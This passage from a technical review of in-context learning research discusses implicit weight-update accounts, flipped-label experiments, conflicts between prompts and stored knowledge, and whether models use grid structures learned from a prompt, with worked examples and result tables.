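- The constructed layer needs to know how many examples there are. If the factor in the calculation above stays at 0.2, adding a third example, (3, 6), changes the prediction for 3 from 6 to 16.8.
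- In a model of LLaMA-7B's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.
- A step of gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order, but the order of examples changes a language model's answers.
- When the researchers compared prompting LLaMA-7B with fine-tuning it on the same examples, the two changed its output probabilities in different ways.

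The argument about zeros is the weakest because the construction isn't unique. Only certain products of the matrices have to match, and rewriting the residual stream in other coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. The argument about order rules out an exact match with this form of gradient descent, but an approximate match disturbed by position signals is still possible. The direct comparison is stronger evidence because it used a real language model. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, and call for studies that more closely reflect how language models are trained and used.

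### Context as a change to the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a change to the MLP's weights can exactly replace part of the prompt in a transformer block made up of an attention layer followed by an MLP. Their proof doesn't require linear attention or regression problems.

Let a be the attention layer's output for a token without the context, and a′ its output with the context. The MLP first multiplies this output by a matrix of weights, W. The block will give the same result without the context if its new weights satisfy

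(W + ΔW)a = Wa′.

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = W(a′ − a). Many matrices satisfy this equation. As long as a isn't zero, the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|².

Multiplying both sides by a confirms this. Since aᵀa equals |a|², the fraction cancels and leaves W(a′ − a). The update has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of aᵀ.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the context changes the attention output from a = (1, 0) to a′ = (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1) and |a|² is 1, so the update is (0, 1) as a column times (1, 0) as a row, which has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The new weights have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying them by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), as required. They leave any input perpendicular to a, such as (0, 1), unchanged.

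In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. To match this part, Dherin and colleagues add a′ − a to the MLP's output bias, a vector that the MLP adds to its result. In the example, a′ − a is (0, 1). They point out that this change to the bias resembles adding a function vector, while the change to W resembles methods that use a rank-one update to edit a fact in a model.

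*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every token position, later blocks and the normalization steps used in practice, but tests it only on small regression problems. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for a block modeled on Google's Gemma models.

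Dherin and colleagues call the weight update implicit because the network never computes it. The actual weights stay fixed, and calculating the update requires running the attention layer both with and without the context.

The update also differs between query tokens. Suppose a second token has an attention output of (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The first token's update leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so it doesn't work for the second token, whose update is instead the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The sum of the two matrices works for both tokens here, but when there are more queries than dimensions, generally no single matrix works for all of them.

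The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network.

Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a series of updates, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. But they note that this form follows from algebra alone. For example, if a weight changes from 3 to 5, that is a step of size 1 down the gradient of the loss −2w. If it then drops to 1, that is a step of the same size down the gradient of 4w. Any series of changes fits this description if the loss can differ at each step. The description means that a network is learning the task only if the losses relate to the task. Dherin and colleagues show that they do in one special case, where linear attention with suitable weights makes the updates add up to one ordinary step of gradient descent on the squared error. This matches von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

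Their experiments add evidence beyond the algebra. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples, and both lowered the error similarly. The researchers also fitted a single update to reproduce one prompt's effect on up to 100 queries. In a one-layer transformer, the more queries they fitted it to, the better it worked on new ones. Linear regression is a favorable case, though, because the examples determine a single linear rule that applies to every query. For a prompt containing a contract or a novel, one fixed update might work much worse.

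The identity explains how a network with fixed weights can behave as if they had changed, since a change in an MLP's input can have the same effect as a change in its weights. It doesn't explain why the context moves the attention output in a useful direction. In the example, everything the model got from the prompt is in the shift from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is an input to the formula. A misleading prompt would produce an equally valid update. So we can't use the identity to predict which tasks a model will learn from its prompt, or where it will fail to use what the prompt contains.

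### Rival explanations and different levels

Several of these accounts can be true of the same forward pass. For example, the predictions of a transformer that solves linear regression might match ridge regression, which is the Bayesian answer under a suitable prior. Repeated steps of gradient descent with weight decay lead to the same answer, and attention layers could carry out those steps. Each block would also satisfy Dherin and colleagues' identity. These accounts describe the network's predictions, the algorithm that produces them, the parts that run it, and an equivalent set of weights.

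The accounts conflict once they are specific enough to make different predictions. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a noise variance of 1, ridge regression predicts 5 for an input of 3, while the single gradient step predicts 6. Adding a third example, (3, 6), changes these predictions to 5.6 and 16.8. Researchers can choose prompts for which the accounts disagree and see which one matches a model's answers.

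In the larger models Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing induction heads while sparing function vector heads did not reduce accuracy much on tasks with examples in the prompt. This is evidence against the claim that induction heads are the main cause of that accuracy, but not against the claim that they help with repeated text.

Whether models adapt to examples in a prompt through function vectors or gradient descent is less settled. A function vector selects a procedure the model already has, while gradient descent would fit a new one to the examples. A language model might use a function vector for antonyms and something closer to gradient descent for an invented rule. One test would be to extract a vector from examples of a rule the model could not have known, such as an arbitrary pairing of words, and insert that vector into a prompt without examples. If the model then applied the rule,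 the vector would have to encode the pairings themselves, not just which known task to perform.

The implicit weight update account holds regardless of which attention heads adapt the model to the prompt or which algorithm they follow. It is therefore compatible with any explanation of those heads and algorithms, and no experiment on a model's answers could favor it over another account.

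## Where adaptation from context fails

Prompts that conflict with a model's stored knowledge or go beyond it are a harder test of premise 4. How well the model adapts depends on which of four things the prompt requires.

| What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Retrieve stored knowledge | "The capital of Poland is" |
| Override stored knowledge | "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" |
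| Recombine facts | "Femp are more dangerous than glon. Are glon more or less dangerous than femp?" |
| Build new structure | "apple bird milk sun sand", where each word is next to the last on a map the model never sees |

Retrieval is the easiest, because nothing in the prompt conflicts with the weights. Most of the function vector experiments were of this kind.

### Flipped labels

In 2022 Min and colleagues found that randomly labeling the examples in a prompt barely reduced a model's accuracy. But random labels don't offer a consistent new mapping to learn, so researchers began to flip labels systematically, for example by marking every favorable review "negative". In 2023 Wei and colleagues reported that large models could follow flipped labels, while small ones kept to the usual meanings.

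Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight newer open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight flipped examples:

| Task | Accuracy with no examples | Gave the true label | Gave the flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 92.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
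| News topics | 76.0% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 40.6% | 71.6% | 28.4% |

On film reviews, the examples roughly canceled the usual meanings but did not establish the new ones. In the last row, flipped examples made the model much more accurate, perhaps by correcting a bias toward one answer.

Krishna Kumar's "semantic override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the reported rate of zero doesn't support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size can't learn flipped labels. Eight examples is also a small number. Bigelow and colleagues found that a model learned flipped labels for financial news, though it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including some that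 aren't transformers, could learn flipped labels on some tasks.

The effect of size is clearer within one family of models. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3 base models 12 labeled sentences and a new one to classify, for example as being about animals or food. They measured the margin, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the label that fits the examples to that of the other label. The 4-billion-weight model's margin was about 5.4 with the usual labels and 0.35 with the labels swapped. Half the sum of these numbers, about 2.9, is the influence of the examples, and half the difference, about 2.5, is the influence of the words' meanings.

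| Model size | Influence of meanings divided by influence of examples | Margin with swapped labels | Equivalent probability of following the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.03 | −0.03 | 49% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.92 | 0.14 | 53% |
| 4 billion | 0.88 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 1.05 | 74% |

The examples and the words' usual meanings both had more influence in larger models, but the influence of the examples grew faster. Gao and Gao also found attention heads that suppress the usual meanings, and the combined effect of these heads rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. This doesn't prove that the heads cause the trend, because the comparison covers only four models from one family. Instruction tuning made both influences about 2.5 times as large in the 4-billion-parameter model but left their ratio unchanged.

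With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", the 4-billion-weight model's margin was about 1.8, far larger than with swapped labels. So the model can learn a new mapping from 12 examples, and most of the difficulty with swapped labels comes from their existing meanings. Similarly, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) finds that examples help models rely on a picture over their training priors, and that larger models gain more from the examples.

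### False statements in the prompt

When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, larger models seem more likely to give the stored answer anyway. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion weights on prompts like the one about Poland and London. They found a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of stored answers.

This trend arises partly because small models have less stored knowledge to override. Some of them could not name the author of any of the books in the test, even without a false statement. The correlation was about 0.8 for authors but only 0.48 for capital cities, which most of the models knew. The trend was also strongest in Qwen3, the family in which Gao and Gao found that larger models followed flipped labels more. The two results are compatible if larger models are better both at storing facts and at working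 out a task from examples. A dozen consistent examples are also much stronger evidence of what the user wants than one false sentence.

Small changes to the prompt can matter more than model size. Changing only the wording of the question shifted how often Qwen3-14B gave its stored answer by 80 percentage points or more. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between a false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of filler lowered that share in some Qwen3 and Ministral models.

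Recent commercial models usually accept a false statement if nothing else in the prompt conflicts with it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, the false statement came before the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's earlier answer. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

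| Model | Statement alone | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

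For Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, one instruction nearly reversed the result. Their answers therefore depend heavily on which source they infer the user wants, and a model that repeats a false statement may still have the correct answer stored. But without a statement in the prompt, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the prompt often had no correct answer to override.

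In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) first asked each question on its own. They then added a realistic news passage containing a false answer and told the model to give the answer it believed if there was any conflict. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of questions about events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of questions about later events. For o4-mini, the figures were 33.9% and 80.5%. Stored knowledge therefore considerably protects these models from false passages, and ignoring the prompt is sometimes right.

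Asking a model to be more careful can make it adopt more false answers. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability but then either answer from it or abstain, the model adopted the false answer for 74.8% of the earlier events. Most of the newly adopted false answers replaced correct ones. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge recovered at least 82% of the lost answers in every model, so the facts were still available.

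### Recombining facts

Models can do more with a fact in the prompt than with the same fact learned through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented facts. One dataset described fictional celebrities, saying, for example, that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked for the name.

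With the whole dataset in its prompt, the model got nearly every reversed question right, but after fine-tuning on the same sentences it got almost none right, worse than guessing. It always chose the names of other celebrities, which it had learned to produce after a description. This failure to use a learned relation backwards is called the reversal curse.

The prompt's advantage was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as femp and glon. In a larger dataset, Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones. A model might learn that "gruds" are a type of "abmes" and that all abmes are "rony", and have to conclude that gruds are rony. The prompt again worked better for reversals and for deductions like this one. But it gave almost no advantage when the only fact the data stated about a category was its parent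 category. Even fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in this dataset, perhaps because other sentences supported the same conclusions.

The researchers then put the training text in a model's prompt, had the model draw inferences from it, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. In many cases, fine-tuning on this expanded data worked better than putting the original text in the prompt. So a model can store the reversed facts in its weights, but it doesn't learn them from training on the original sentences alone.

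A compact store would keep each relation once and use it in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found little evidence of this, even in models whose training objective had overcome the reversal curse. These models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries, and they succeeded only when training had required them to predict both names. When the sentence stating the relation is in the prompt, the model doesn't need a second entry, because attention can find either name and retrieve the other.

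### A map built from the prompt

The hardest case is to build a structure that exists only in the prompt. Suppose someone arranges nine common words like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | apple | bird | milk |
| Center | rock | sand | sun |
| Bottom | code | math | plane |

A random walk moves to a neighboring word at each step, producing text such as "apple bird milk sun sand math". A model given only this text has to predict a valid next word. After "math", that would be "code", "sand" or "plane".

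Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on larger grids, often with 16 words. They averaged the activations for each word over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the plotted averages increasingly formed the shape of the grid. The squared distances between the averages for neighboring words reached their minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues suggest that the model reorganizes its representations to fit the new structure, which lets it make valid predictions.

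They also placed the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring. The usual weekday ring remained in the two directions with the most variance, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still followed the new order once the prompt was long enough. As with the science questions in the effective rank experiments, the directions with the most variance were a poor guide to what the model was using.

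### Whether the model uses the map

A model can predict a valid next word without a map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, an induction head can predict "bird" after "apple" again, which is always a valid step. Arditi (2026) tested this explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* by removing attention heads from the same model.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the 16-word grid | Grid shape in the activations |
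|---|---|---|
| None | About 90% | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 40% | Remained |
| Top 32 heads that attend to the previous token | About 30% | Disrupted |
| 32 other heads, chosen at random | About 85% | Not reported |

Without the induction heads, the grid shape survived but accuracy collapsed, so the shape is not enough for good predictions.

Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of attention heads that attend to the previous token. In a walk, the previous word is always a neighbor, so these heads mix some of "bird" into "apple" and vice versa. Over many occurrences, the average representations of neighboring words become similar. When Arditi started with 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbors, one round produced the grid. This doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in a long walk, since the heads are active from the beginning.

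Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies from the prompt and uses its larger structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring made of the same words, and found both shapes in the activations, in perpendicular subspaces. Copying the last token's late-layer activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt made the model favor grid neighbors. This is weak evidence that the model uses the larger structure, because late activations at the last token may already contain the predicted words. Their steering experiment is more convincing. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations to ring prompts recovered about 45% of the difference in predictions, while random vectors had almost no effect. Steering worked much less well for pairs of words that hadn't appeared next to each other in the prompt, so the predictions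 still seem to depend heavily on copying.

### Deployable and inert representations

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could use the map for anything else. They call a representation deployable in a context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if it doesn't, even if researchers can read it from the activations. A flexibly deployable representation is deployable even in contexts unlike the one that produced it.

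The experiments covered three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2 13B, with up to 27 billion weights. In the first experiment, the models reliably continued a walk when it was in their own partly written answer. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message, with an instruction to predict the next word. The grid shape in the activations was just as clear in both cases, and longer walks didn't help.

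Arditi's explanation would account for this drop. In the partly written answer, the current token is the last word of the walk, so an induction head can look for what followed that word earlier. In the other format, several formatting tokens come after the walk, so the model has to find the last word before it can look up a neighbor.

The second experiment required the models to use the map more directly. After the walk, they saw examples of a rule such as "move two steps down", which would turn "apple" into "code" in the small grid above, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a 4-by-4 grid, the models got about 40% right, whether the rule was one step down or two.

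Even this may overstate what they learned. For one step down, choosing a random neighbor would be right 33% of the time. For the two-step rule, the prompt gave six of the grid's eight possible pairs as examples. The examples left out only three words besides the one in question, so choosing one of those three at random would also be right a third of the time.

When the researchers instead listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some of the models got more than 75% right. So those models could learn the rule, and their main problem was working out the layout from the walk.

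Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most could continue a walk from the user's message, and some did fairly well on the rule task when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt stated the layout. When they had to describe the structure from the walk alone, they usually recognized a grid of the right size. Telling reasoning models the grid's size and the kind of rule helped, but they still made mistakes. Current models are much stronger than these four, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

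### Three explanations

One explanation is that compression gives models strong priors about common facts and the usual meanings of words. If so, arbitrary labels should be easier to learn than flipped ones, well-known facts should be harder to override than obscure ones, and enough examples should overcome a word's usual meaning. The experiments support all three predictions. The Bayesian account treats these effects as the ordinary result of a prior over known tasks. But strong priors don't explain the failures on grids, because "apple" and "sand" have no usual positions to unlearn, and models did better with the same words when the prompt stated their coordinates.

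Another possibility is that models were trained on too little text like these prompts. Questions about a passage are common in training data, even if the words femp and glon are not, while rules about positions on an unstated map must be very rare. If so, models should do well on new content in a familiar form, and training on many such maps should help with maps of a new shape. Similarly, the orbit transformer learned to continue orbits but not to compute forces.

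Lepori and colleagues came closest to testing this when they put three rounds of the task in one prompt, each with a walk and solved examples on the same grid. The models still did badly, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a few examples in a prompt are a poor substitute for training.

The third explanation is that the model has the information but can't carry it to where it would be used. Lepori and colleagues found that the grid shape was weaker in the activations for the solved examples than in those for the walk, even though the words were the same. The order of a transformer's layers could cause this. At each layer, a token can attend only to what earlier tokens had computed by that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the grid is clear at layer 26 of 32. A grid that forms there is available only to the last few layers of later tokens, which leaves few layers to work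 out a rule and apply it.

Text doesn't have this limit, because every written token starts again at the first layer. This would explain why stating the coordinates helps so much, and why reasoning models, which can write down what they have worked out, do somewhat better. But turning off Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning often improved its scores, which doesn't fit this account well.

The third explanation also assumes that the model has a usable map. If the grid shape is only a by-product of mixing neighboring words, the model fails because it never builds one. Researchers could test this by copying each word's activations from the walk into the solved examples, at a layer early enough for the model to use them. Accuracy should rise if the model has a usable map but can't carry it forward, and should change little if the shape is a by-product.
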